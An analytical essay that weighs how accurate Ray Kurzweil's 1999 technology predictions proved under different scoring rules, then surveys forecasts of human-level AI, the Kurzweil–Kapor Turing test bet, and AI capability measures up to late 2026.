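Kurzweil scored his predictions for 2009 twice. Early in 2010 a blogger listed seven that seemed wrong, and Kurzweil replied that the book contained 108. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (2010), he counted 89 as entirely correct and 13 as "essentially correct", meaning they would come true within a few years, for a total of 102 out of 108, or 94 per cent.

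By October 2010, Kurzweil had found 147 predictions for 2009 in the same book. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), he counted 115 as correct, 12 as essentially correct, 17 as partly correct and 3 as wrong. His score fell to 86 per cent.

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, wanted independent scores. For *Assessing Kurzweil*, which he posted in January 2013, he divided the 2009 predictions into 172 statements. Nine volunteers gave 531 ratings on a five-point scale: true, weakly true, cannot decide, weakly false and false. They rated 42 per cent true or weakly true and 46 per cent false or weakly false.

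Volunteers on another website, Youtopia, were harsher, rating 30 per cent of the statements true and 57 per cent false. They could choose which statements to rate, whereas Armstrong's nine raters followed a random order. Armstrong had also told his raters, but not the Youtopia volunteers, to ignore neighbouring statements. The Youtopia volunteers may therefore have marked down some true statements because they appeared next to false ones.

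In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise for 2019, with 105 statements and 34 volunteers. They gave 3,078 ratings, which divide as follows (the percentages are rounded):

| Rating | Share of ratings |
|---|---|
| True | 12 per cent |
| Weakly true | 12 per cent |
| Cannot decide | 10 per cent |
| Weakly false | 15 per cent |
| False | 52 per cent |

Kurzweil's score therefore fell from 42 per cent for predictions ten years ahead to 24 per cent for predictions twenty years ahead. The comparison is slightly unfair to the twenty-year predictions. In the first study, Armstrong accepted anything that came true by 2011, but in the second he allowed no extra time and asked the volunteers to ignore the effects of the pandemic.

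The software engineer Dan Luu gave Kurzweil the lowest accuracy score, 7 per cent. Luu checked a Wikipedia list that Peter Diamandis, Kurzweil's partner in Singularity University, had cited to support the 86 per cent figure. That list differs from Kurzweil's list of 147, so the two percentages are not strictly comparable. Luu also favours counting anything short of "true" as false.

Luu objects that Armstrong's 12 per cent is a share of ratings, not of predictions. When he averaged the ratings for each statement, only 3 of the 105 came out as "true" and 32 as "false". But averaging makes both extremes rare. If 26 out of 30 people call a statement true and four call it false, the average rounds to "weakly true". Skipped statements, which also worried Luu, can't have mattered much, because the 24 volunteers who rated everything supplied 82 per cent of the ratings. Armstrong's totals fairly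 summarise what the volunteers thought, but they aren't a count of true predictions.

### Four predictions under three rules

Kurzweil accepts predictions that come true a few years late, and he usually interprets ambiguous words in whichever way makes the prediction true. Armstrong's instructions, given in full in a companion post to *Assessing Kurzweil*, allow no benefit of the doubt. They define a prediction as something a person in 1999 could have used to make a profit. An even stricter scorer would require every part of a prediction to be true by the stated date.

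The following four predictions show how much this matters:

- **Privacy, for 2019.** People would use nearly unbreakable encryption, but privacy would remain a major political issue, with almost everyone's every move stored in a database somewhere. This was among the volunteers' highest-rated statements.
- **Artificial touch, for 2019.** An "all-enveloping tactile environment" would be widely available and fully convincing. Every volunteer who rated this called it false.
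- **Supercomputers, for 2009.** A top machine would perform 20 quadrillion operations per second. IBM's Sequoia reached that peak speed in 2012.
- **The underclass, for 2009.** Its size would be stable. Armstrong could not score this one, because growing income inequality suggested that the underclass was expanding, while rising graduation rates suggested that it was shrinking.

| Prediction | Kurzweil's rules | Armstrong's rules | Strict rules |
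|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Correct | True | True |
| Artificial touch | Wrong | False | False |
| Supercomputers | Essentially correct | False | False |
| The underclass | Probably correct | Cannot decide | Left out |
| **Score** | **3 of 4** | **1 of 4** | **1 of 3** |

### Late arrivals, common use and split sentences

Lateness explains only a small part of the gap between Kurzweil's score and the volunteers'. If he had not counted the 12 late predictions as correct, his score would still be 78 per cent, nearly twice theirs. The volunteers had also allowed his predictions two extra years to come true.

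Kurzweil defends counting them on the grounds that his critics expected such things to take decades or centuries, or never happen. If a machine passed as human in 2033 instead of 2029, he argues, his view of the future would still be right. That argument is reasonable for a forecast made thirty years ahead but less convincing for one made ten years ahead, particularly as he took up forecasting because he thought most inventions fail through bad timing. IEEE Spectrum pointed out that anyone who launched a product in the 2000s that relied on self-driving cars or widespread speech translation could have been in trouble.

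Kurzweil's scores depend heavily on how words such as "common" are interpreted. He predicted that three-dimensional chips would be commonly used by 2009, and he marked this as true because makers of image sensors and some other specialised chips stacked their circuits. In the same document, he cited a forecast that chips using the leading stacking method would have 6 per cent of the semiconductor market by 2015.

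His other verdicts are similar. He had predicted computers "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry", and he counted phones in shirt pockets as fulfilling this. He had also predicted that people would typically have at least a dozen computers on and around their bodies. He got close to a dozen by including the printer on the desk, and he expected to pass that number soon by counting each processor core as a computer. A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* suggested that he says "common" when he means that something is on sale. Many of the predictions are true in that sense, but few readers in 1999 would have understood them that way.

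The score also depends on how scorers divide the text into predictions. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel by 2009, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. This is false if counted as one prediction but half right if counted as two, because local roads were still conventional.

Before recruiting volunteers, Armstrong had scored ten randomly chosen paragraphs himself and found five at least weakly true. He calculated from this small sample that there was only about a 1 per cent chance that the true rate was as high as Kurzweil's 86 per cent. Another reader scored the same ten paragraphs but required every part of each to be basically right, and gave Kurzweil only 10 to 20 per cent. That reader expected sentence-by-sentence scoring to give a higher figure.

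Splitting can also lower a score. If three statements depend on a fourth and the fourth is wrong, one mistake counts as four.

### Errors by subject

Kurzweil's predictions about virtual reality failed most clearly. The volunteers agreed perfectly on only five of the 105 statements for 2019, and rated all five false. The next table gives average ratings on a scale from 1 (true) to 5 (false).

| Subject | Statement about 2019 | Average |
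|---|---|---|
| Society | The human underclass is still an issue | 1.3 |
| Society | Encryption is strong but privacy is still a political issue | 1.4 |
| Hardware | Computers are largely invisible and embedded everywhere | 4.4 |
| Virtual reality | Phone calls routinely include three-dimensional images projected into the eyes | 5.0 |
| Virtual reality | People can be fooled about whether someone is physically present | 5.0 |
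| Virtual reality | Convincing artificial touch is widely available | 5.0 |
| Virtual reality | People commonly use it for medical examinations and sex | 5.0 |
| Virtual reality | People often prefer it even when a human partner is nearby | 5.0 |

The last five statements all depend on the same technology, so splitting them turned one mistake into several. But counting them as a single failure would reduce the share of false ratings only from 52 to about 50 per cent.

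It is less clear that the hardware predictions failed. One reader thought the low rating for the prediction about invisible computers was unjustifiable, since keys, toothbrushes and charging cables now contain chips. The volunteers also disagreed sharply about whether electronic memory had "fully replaced" spinning disks. Most new laptops no longer had the disks, but data centres still used them, so the prediction was false as written.

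Kurzweil's predictions about biology are harder to score because he hedged. His largest claim, an expected lifespan of over one hundred by 2019, failed on the ordinary reading. Before 2009, he had high hopes for drugs that starve tumours by stopping blood vessel growth. IEEE Spectrum noted that the book's formal discussion predicts only that these drugs will help to reduce cancer. In another chapter, a fictional interviewer from the future tells him that the drugs have stopped most cancers from being major killers, and he replies that he had not been willing to predict that. A scorer could count the cancer prediction as a modest success or a large failure.

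Another commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* suggested that Kurzweil overestimated changes in hardware and biology but did much better on software. The commenter cited his predictions of speech recognition, live captions and translation apps, which they thought had really come true only in the few years before 2020.

Armstrong's ten paragraphs allow a rough test of this for 2009. Three concern software that handles language. Dictation had not overtaken typing, but spoken interfaces were beginning to spread and reading devices for blind people existed, so two of the three were at least weakly true, compared with three of the other seven. The difference is in the expected direction, but changing one verdict could remove it.

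The predictions for 2019 that were rated best were about society rather than software, but no simple division by subject explains the results. Another reader looked for a few underlying patterns in the ratings that might explain which predictions did well, and the strongest accounted for only 14 per cent of the variation.

### The 2019 failures in 2026

Rescoring some of the 2019 predictions now helps separate those that were too early from those that were wrong. The best score any of them can get is "late", because they all missed their date. The wording comes from *Some of Kurzweil's predictions in 1999 about 2019*, a list posted online, and other excerpts from the book.

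| Prediction for 2019 | Result in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Intelligent software teachers conduct most learning, and people rarely use paper books | Teachers late; the rest still false |
| People begin to have relationships with automated companions | True, perhaps on time |
| People use computers mostly through gestures and speech | Still false |
| Displays in glasses and contact lenses are the main interface | Still false |
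| A $1,000 computer matches the human brain | Still false by Kurzweil's estimate of the brain |
| Electronic memory has fully replaced spinning disks | Still false |
| Three-dimensional nanotube lattices are a prevalent form of circuitry | Still false |

*Kurzweils bad predictions about 2019* (2019) objected that nobody could download a history teacher and talk to it as they would to a human one. People can now do roughly that with a language model, but Kurzweil predicted that most learning would happen this way, and it does not. He also predicted that people would be starting to form relationships with artificial companions by 2019. Companion chatbots already existed that year, so a lenient scorer could have accepted the prediction then. They now have millions of users.

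Kurzweil predicted that carbon nanotubes would be a "prevalent" form of circuitry by 2019, but the computers people buy still run on silicon. If a working prototype were enough, he would have been right by that date. Physics Today's *The carbon nanotube integrated circuit goes three dimensional* describes an experimental chip with more than two million nanotube transistors in stacked layers. Harvard's *Publications*, a research group's list of its papers, includes work on a 16-bit processor made entirely from nanotube transistors and on moving the technology into commercial factories.

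The predictions that have at least partly come true depend on software, while most of the failures depend on hardware. This supports a weaker version of the commenter's suggestion, namely that Kurzweil's software predictions were more likely to be merely early. The seven predictions are not a random sample, though, so they cannot show how much more likely.

### What a fair test needs

Forecasters can easily score highly by predicting the obvious. Luu gives 100 per cent to the economist Bryan Caplan, who mostly bets against other people's bold claims. Among futurists, Luu gives the physicist Michio Kaku 3 per cent and Patrick Dixon 10 per cent, so Kurzweil's 7 per cent is ordinary for the group. The software engineer Steve Yegge, who wrote about a field he knew well, scored 50 per cent.

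Armstrong told his volunteers to ignore whether a prediction was trivial, so "computers will get faster" would have earned full credit. IEEE Spectrum complained that even Kurzweil's best-known success was unoriginal. In 1990 he predicted that portable computers would connect people to international networks of libraries and databases, but by 1987 the French were already using almost three million terminals to look up phone numbers and exchange messages with strangers.

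The difficulty of Kurzweil's predictions can also count in his favour. A forecaster who got a quarter of his bold predictions right twenty years ahead might be very good, if nobody else could have done better. *Assessing Kurzweil* describes even 30 per cent as much better than chance, but nobody has worked out what share would come true by chance.

A fair baseline for Kurzweil's predictions would be other forecasts from the same period about the same questions. One commenter proposed using a 1998 book by Joseph McMoneagle, who claimed to see the future psychically. McMoneagle predicted that the average computer in 2008 would have 128 megabytes of memory, far less than it actually had. Beating him would not prove much, and a harder test would be to compare Kurzweil's predictions with those of simple rules, such as assuming that each trend continues at its old rate or that people's habits stay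 the same.

Scorers should also not know who made each forecast. Another reader suggested giving some scorers the opposite of each prediction, such as "technology X will not be common" instead of "technology X will be common". If most scorers in both groups accepted the version they were given, the scores would reflect a tendency to agree.

Forecasters could make their predictions easier to score by stating probabilities. AI Impacts' *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”* uses the Brier score, which squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. Lower scores are better. Someone who says 50 per cent every time scores 0.25, while someone who says 90 per cent every time and is right a quarter of the time scores 0.61. Kurzweil attached no probabilities to his 1999 predictions, so nobody can calculate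 his Brier score, but he wrote as if he were very confident.

In *Predictions scorecard*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks colour-codes his own dated predictions as right, too optimistic or too pessimistic. Scoring Kurzweil's predictions the same way would show the direction of his errors, which a percentage score does not show. Most of his clear failures were too optimistic.

### What the record implies for 2029 and 2045

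Some readers thought the predictions Kurzweil made in 1999 about 2009 had mostly come true by 2019. This could mean that his predictions are always ten years early, in which case his dates would be easy to correct, or that he expects everything to happen twice as fast as it does. Both explanations fit a ten-year delay on a ten-year forecast, so these predictions don't show which one is right.

The two explanations imply very different dates for the later predictions. If Kurzweil is always ten years early, human-level machines would arrive in 2039 and the singularity in 2055. If progress takes twice as long as he expects, counting from 1999 for the first forecast and 2005 for the second, the dates would be 2059 and 2085. The first explanation implies that his predictions for 2019 should have come true by 2029, so the results that year will begin to distinguish the two. One reader who compared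 the explanations gave the first a 15 per cent chance and the second 25 per cent, leaving 60 per cent for neither. The results so far fit that doubt, since some predictions came true on time, some came late and others show little sign of coming true.

Measurements of what AI systems do now are much better evidence about 2029 than Kurzweil's record on jewellery and virtual reality. If that record were the only evidence, 24 per cent would probably still be too high an estimate of the chance that 2029 is right, because the score includes easy predictions and Kurzweil chose 2029 thirty years in advance.

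Kurzweil's record is more useful for judging his 2045 prediction than his prediction of human-level AI, because there is less direct evidence about anything so far ahead. It also gives more reason to doubt the 2045 prediction. Human-level AI mainly requires software and the computers to run it, while merging with machines also requires nanobots, brain interfaces and new medicine. Kurzweil's 1999 predictions about physical devices and the human body have mostly failed so far, and even his successful software predictions often came true late.

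## Forecast dates for human-level and superhuman machines

Kurzweil's date of 2029 for machines as intelligent as humans is one of many. Such forecasts go back to the 1950s, and some of the dates have passed. They are hard to compare because some forecasters predicted computers with the brain's raw computing power, others machines that match or surpass people, and others the upheaval that might follow.

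IEEE Spectrum's special report on the singularity (2008) is a good collection of opposing views from the 2000s. The engineering magazine printed essays by supporters and sceptics, among them Rodney Brooks, and asked ten scientists and technologists for their opinions. The ten included the psychologist Steven Pinker, Gordon Moore of Moore's law, and Douglas Hofstadter, who builds computer models of thought.

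| Forecaster | Event | Date | Stated confidence | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | Ultraintelligent machine | By 2000 | "More probable than not" | Failed |
| Moravec, 1988 | Hardware equal to the brain | 2010 | None | Met, by his estimate of the brain |
| Vinge, 1993 | Technological means to create superhuman intelligence | By 2023 | Stated as fact | Unscorable |
| Vinge, 1993 | Creation of superhuman intelligence | By 2023 | "I believe" | Failed |
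| Vinge, 1993 | Creation of superhuman intelligence | 2005–2030 | Surprised if outside this range | Open |
| Bostrom, 1997 | Superintelligence | By about 2033 | Made a case for it | Open |
| Moravec, 1998 | Hardware equal to the brain in cheap machines | 2020s | None | Met, by his estimate of the brain |
| Singularity Institute, 2001 | AI beyond human level | 2005–2020 | "Probably" 2008 or 2010 | Failed |
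| Kurzweil, 2005 | Human-level machines | 2029 | Had bet money on it | Open |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | The singularity | 2045 | None | Open |
| Brooks, 2008 | Human-level AI | Not before 2030 | Strong suspicion | Open |
| Hofstadter, 2008 | The singularity | Not for a couple of centuries | Doubt | Open |
| Moore, 2008 | The singularity | Not "for a long time" | Could not say why | Unscorable |
| Moravec, quoted in 2009 | Mobile robot with a human intellect | By 2040 | "I believe" | Open |

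Good claimed only that his machine was more likely than not to be built, so his failed forecast is weak evidence of bad judgement. The Singularity Institute's failed forecast reflects worse on its judgement because Yudkowsky's small team expected to build such a machine itself, according to Ben Garfinkel's essay *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022).

Vinge has three rows because he made three claims. In his abstract, he forecast that the technological means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years. In the body of the paper, he forecast that superhuman intelligence itself would be created in the same period, then added a range of 2005 to 2030. No superhuman intelligence existed by 2023, but nobody can yet say whether the means to create it did. If someone builds such a machine by enlarging the language models of 2023, Vinge could fairly claim that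 the means existed on time, but if it takes a new idea, his forecast about the means was wrong too.

In the 2008 special report, Vinge stood by 2030, provided that no catastrophe intervened. In 1993 he had based his date largely on the hardware trend, but he now wrote that using trends for outright forecasts was "asking for embarrassment" and that they only raised the possibility of a singularity. He was responding to the philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2008), whose *Singular Simplicity*, in the same issue, attacked such extrapolations and called the story of the singularity sweeping, dramatic, simple and wrong.

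The hardware forecasts were the most accurate. Bostrom put the brain's computing power between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷ operations per second. He expected the fastest supercomputers to reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the upper one between 2015 and 2024. IBM's Blue Gene/L passed 10¹⁴ in 2005, and China's Sunway TaihuLight had a peak speed above 10¹⁷ in 2016.

The same forecasters were less consistent about when machines would reach human-level intelligence. In a later article, *When Machines Outsmart Humans*, Bostrom said only that such machines might well appear within half a century. Moravec's date of 2040 comes from a Scientific American article quoted in Zygbot's *I think, therefore I am . . . a robot?* (2009). Grace (2015) notes that by 2009 Moravec had lengthened his forecast, allowing another twenty to thirty years to close the gap between machines and people.

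Most of the sceptics gave no date. Pinker saw "not the slightest reason to believe in a coming singularity", a view that only the singularity itself could refute. Of the ten people the magazine questioned, the blog Biology in Science Fiction (2008) counted only three who expected a singularity within seventy years.

### Twenty years away

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) examines 95 predictions that gave a date for human-level machines. Researchers at the Singularity Institute had found them among 257 predictions about AI in a search of the literature back to 1950. Armstrong reduced each dated prediction to a single year, using the midpoint of a range or the year to which a forecaster gave a 50 per cent chance. If a forecaster had dated only superintelligence, or a machine slightly below human level, he used that date unchanged.

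The forecast dates often differed by fifty years. Forecasters most often predicted a date about twenty years ahead, with 34 of the 95 forecasts (36 per cent) falling 16 to 25 years after they were made. Forecasters may favour this distance because it is near enough to make their work seem important but far enough away that nobody will hold them to it during their careers. The clustering fits that suspicion but doesn't prove it, because people who honestly expected AI in about twenty years would produce the same pattern.

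Armstrong and Sotala also mistakenly reported that experts and non-experts chose almost identical dates, which suggested that expertise didn't help with these forecasts. Katja Grace of AI Impacts showed in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016) that they had misread a column in their spreadsheet. The column recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, not whether the person making it was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala agreed with her. The error doesn't affect the clustering at twenty years, which doesn't depend on who counts as an expert.

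They also tested the "Maes-Garreau law", the claim that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. For 55 predictions they could estimate how long the forecaster would live. Only 12 of the dates (22 per cent) fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. If the dates were scattered evenly over the thirty years on either side of that point, 18 per cent would fall that close by chance, so the group did not follow the law.

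The law does fit the two best-known forecasters, Kurzweil and Vinge. In 2005, an American man of Kurzweil's age could expect to live until about 2028, a year before Kurzweil's date for human-level machines. In 1993, a man of Vinge's age could expect to live until about 2021, two years before Vinge's date. But two cases are too few to support the law, and Kurzweil kept the same date as he aged.

Armstrong and Sotala's theoretical argument may matter more than their counts. Experts judge well when they get quick feedback on repeated, similar tasks, and nobody forecasting the first human-level machine has had such feedback. Armstrong and Sotala also distinguish "grind" from "insight". People predict grind fairly well, as when a manager estimates how long a large project will take, but they can't predict insight, and mathematicians seldom try to say when someone will prove a famous conjecture.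 A forecaster who predicts AI directly from computing power treats the problem as pure grind and has to show that no new insight is necessary, which most did not try to do.

### The bet between Kurzweil and Kapor

Kurzweil tied his 2029 date to the Turing test, which other people could apply. In his 2005 book, as quoted by AI Impacts, he expected computers to pass the test by the end of the 2020s, "indicating intelligence indistinguishable from that of biological humans". In the test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge can't reliably tell which is which.

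In 2002 Mitchell Kapor, who founded the software company Lotus, bet Kurzweil that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. Kapor thought that people draw on bodily experience and emotion that a machine could not learn from text. The stake is $20,000, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), and goes to a charity of the winner's choice.

Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, sets out the rules. Three judges each interview four candidates, one computer and three people, by text for two hours per candidate. That makes 24 hours of interviews in a single trial. The people must not have enhanced their intelligence with machines. A committee chooses the judges and the human candidates. Kurzweil and Kapor, or their representatives, each hold one seat on it, and those two members choose a third. The computer has to meet two conditions:

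- At least two of the three judges decide that it is human.
- The judges rank all four candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank equals or beats that of at least two of the three people.

The second condition is harder to meet. Suppose the computer imitates people so well that each judge can only pick a candidate at random as the machine. Each judge then has a three-in-four chance of being wrong, so the computer fools at least two of them 84 per cent of the time, but it has only a somewhat better than even chance of ranking high enough. A session consists of at least three trials, but the rules don't specify how many the computer must pass, so the committee may have to settle that point to decide the bet.

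Machines have already passed shorter versions of the Turing test. In 2014 a chatbot called Eugene Goostman, posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, persuaded a third of the judges at an event in London that it was human. Kurzweil talked to it and was not impressed. He said he expected a long period of doubtful claims before a real success.

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran a much better experiment, described in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). The judges were students and paid online participants. Each judge chatted with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then tried to pick the human. The next table shows how often they picked the machine.

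| System | Judged to be the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, told to play a shy young person who uses slang | 73 per cent |
| Llama 3.1, with the same instructions | 56 per cent |
| GPT-4.5, without the character | 36 per cent |
| ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s | 23 per cent |
| GPT-4o, without the character | 21 per cent |

ELIZA's low score shows that the judges weren't just guessing. They picked GPT-4.5 as the human over a real person nearly three times out of four. It met Turing's original standard, which required only that a machine do well in five minutes of questioning.

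GPT-4.5's success does not settle the bet. In five minutes a judge can send only a few messages, and most people spend them on small talk. In two hours, a judge could teach the candidate an invented game and see whether it improves, return to something it said an hour earlier, or try tricks known to catch language models. Judges selected by a committee for the purpose would know such tricks. The large effect of the character also suggests that GPT-4.5 succeeded partly through style, which is harder to rely on over a long conversation.

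Nobody appears to have run a trial under the bet's own rules. In September 2025, the 524 people forecasting on *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020), a question on the public forecasting website Metaculus, together put the probability at 85 per cent. A separate Metaculus question asked when a machine would pass a tougher version with informed and hostile judges, and the median answer from 174 people was April 2029.

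Even if Kurzweil wins, the machine might not have human-level intelligence, because it could pass as human for two hours and still be unable to do a job for two months. A machine that is better than people at most things could also fail the test because it is too quick or too knowledgeable to seem human.

### What AI systems can do in late 2026

METR's time horizon is the closest thing to a general measure of progress. It is the length of task, measured by how long the task takes a human, that a system completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives a horizon of about four minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and about three and a half hours for GPT-5, released in August 2025. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) puts an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more.

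METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few long tasks. The tasks are also mostly programming problems with clear instructions and automatic scoring, which suit machines better than ordinary office work. A system that fails half the time is not a substitute for an employee, even if it is very useful to one who can check its work.

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can learn something new. It consists of small computer games that come without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best leading AI model scored 0.5 per cent. According to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with standard software around it, and 99.9 per cent with software that used OpenAI's own methods for managing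 the model's memory. The lower score is the fairer comparison with other models. The gap between the two scores shows how much a result can depend on the software around a model.

Progress in mathematics has been as fast. Epoch AI's FrontierMath includes a top tier of research-level problems whose answers a computer can check. The best score on this tier was about 5 per cent in July 2025. The Chinese outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent in September 2026. The two scores come from slightly different sets of problems, because Epoch AI published a corrected version in between, after finding errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems. Those errors may have caused some of the early failures, but they can't explain a rise of this size.

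All three measures use tasks with a definite right answer, and AI agents look less capable on open-ended work. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering by themselves, but the original researchers judged both results unacceptable. Two cases are a very small sample, but the results are consistent with OpenAI's finding that its research system often needs human help with longer tasks.

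Machines are further behind in physical skill. In his 2008 essay, Brooks listed four abilities that any human-level machine would need: the object recognition of a two-year-old, the language of a four-year-old, the dexterity of a six-year-old and the social understanding of an eight-year-old. Machines have clearly reached the language standard and, in most practical uses, the object recognition standard. They imitate social understanding well in conversation, although it is hard to tell how much they understand. No robot can yet handle unfamiliar objects as well as a six-year-old.

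### Current forecasts

Kurzweil's forecast of 2029 was unusually early when he made it. It is now among the dates given by people who follow AI closely, but is still about twenty years earlier than those given by broader groups of experts.

The earliest forecasts in the next table come from the AI Futures Project, a group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. The broadest come from the Forecasting Research Institute, which questions experts and "superforecasters" (people with strong records of predicting events), and from AI Impacts, which surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023.

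| Forecast | Event | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | An AI company would sooner lose all its human programmers than its AI ones | Mid-2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | General AI | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's superforecasters, 2026 | AI beats a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047, if before 2100 |
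| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, 2026 | The same | 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |

Much of the disagreement comes from differing definitions. Kokotajlo's definition covers only programming. Metaculus' weaker standard requires one system to pass a fairly easy Turing test, do well on two written tests and learn an old video game. Its stronger standard adds a two-hour Turing test with hostile judges and a robot that can assemble a model car. The Forecasting Research Institute leaves out physical work but sets a very high standard for everything else, so a machine could win Kurzweil his bet and still fall far short of that standard.

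Researchers' forecasts depend on how the question is worded, even when the questions describe nearly the same thing. AI Impacts asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when machines could do every occupation. Grace and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) that the medians were 2047 and 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the second date should not be 69 years later. The gap shows that researchers don't have firm views about the date.

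Most forecasts have moved earlier. AI Impacts' estimate of 2047 was thirteen years earlier than the one from its survey a year before. Metaculus' date for general AI was about fifty years away in 2020 and had moved to about 2031 by early 2025, according to Benjamin Todd's *Shrinking AGI timelines* (2025). It has since moved later by about a year. *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Kokotajlo's group, placed automated programming in 2027, but by the end of 2025 he expected it in late 2029. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, then moved the date up to mid-2028, partly because METR's time horizons were doubling faster than they had assumed.

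The forecasts of the Forecasting Research Institute's experts have hardly changed. In its 2022 tournament, they gave a 46 per cent chance of artificial general intelligence by 2050. In 2026, they gave an 80 per cent chance of it before 2100 and, if it came by then, an even chance that it would come by 2050, which implies about a 40 per cent chance by 2050. The questions differ because the 2022 one depended on whether Nick Bostrom would agree that such a machine existed. Even so, the stability is surprising after four years of rapid progress. The institute has said that recent test results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress in AI.

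Forecasts that keep moving earlier may have been too late at first, but forecasters may also be reacting to recent news. Forecasters who knew their own biases would be as likely to revise their dates later as earlier. The long run of revisions towards earlier dates is therefore a reason to put Kurzweil's 2029 well within the range of possible dates, but not to treat it as the most likely date under the more demanding definitions.

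### Forecasters and sceptics of the 2000s

The singularity forecasters were closer to right about computing power. Several people in the 2008 special report doubted that computers would soon match the brain. The neurobiologist Steven Rose suspected that the brain's computing power was many orders of magnitude greater than singularity enthusiasts claimed. He could still be right, but the computing power of the largest data centres has since grown by many orders of magnitude too.

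They were also closer to being right about language and vision. In the same issue, the neuroscientists Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi proposed a test in which a machine concisely describes what is happening in a picture and how the objects in it relate to one another. They wrote that no program came close. Language models now do this routinely. Few people would now accept it as the test of consciousness that Koch and Tononi intended, but the two clearly thought passing it would take something much more like a mind. Pinker warned that processing power was not "a pixie dust that magically solves all your problems". It was not enough by itself, as he said, but it contributed far more than his remark implied.

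Kurzweil's and Brooks's forecasts for human-level machines were closer than their reputations suggest. Kurzweil said 2029. Brooks said not before 2030, and thought the four abilities he listed might take ten years or a hundred. If the machines arrive in the early 2030s, both men will have been nearly right. Hofstadter's estimate of a "couple of centuries" looks much too long, and he seems to agree. He told an interviewer in 2023 that some of his most basic beliefs about the world were collapsing.

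The sceptics were more accurate about physical technology and human lifespan. Moore doubted that machines would match human fingers even if they surpassed human intellects, and robots' hands still lag far behind language models. The physicist Richard Jones compared the gap between the nanotechnology of 2008 and medical nanobots to that between a horse-drawn buggy and interplanetary travel. Nanobots still fall far short of what Kurzweil described. IEEE Spectrum's *Waiting for the Rapture* predicted that technology would change people's lives without making them indefinitely long, and death rates so far are consistent with that prediction.

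The early forecasters did worst at predicting superhuman intelligence, since Good, the Singularity Institute and Vinge all named dates that passed without it. Jeff Hawkins, the founder of Palm Computing, made the sceptics' best argument on this point. He expected machines to become more intelligent than people, perhaps quickly, but thought that a runaway explosion would never happen, because intelligence comes largely from experience and training and not just from a better design. Training a leading model still takes months, so his reasoning has held up. If he is right, machines could surpass people within Vinge's range of dates without causing the sudden break Vinge expected.
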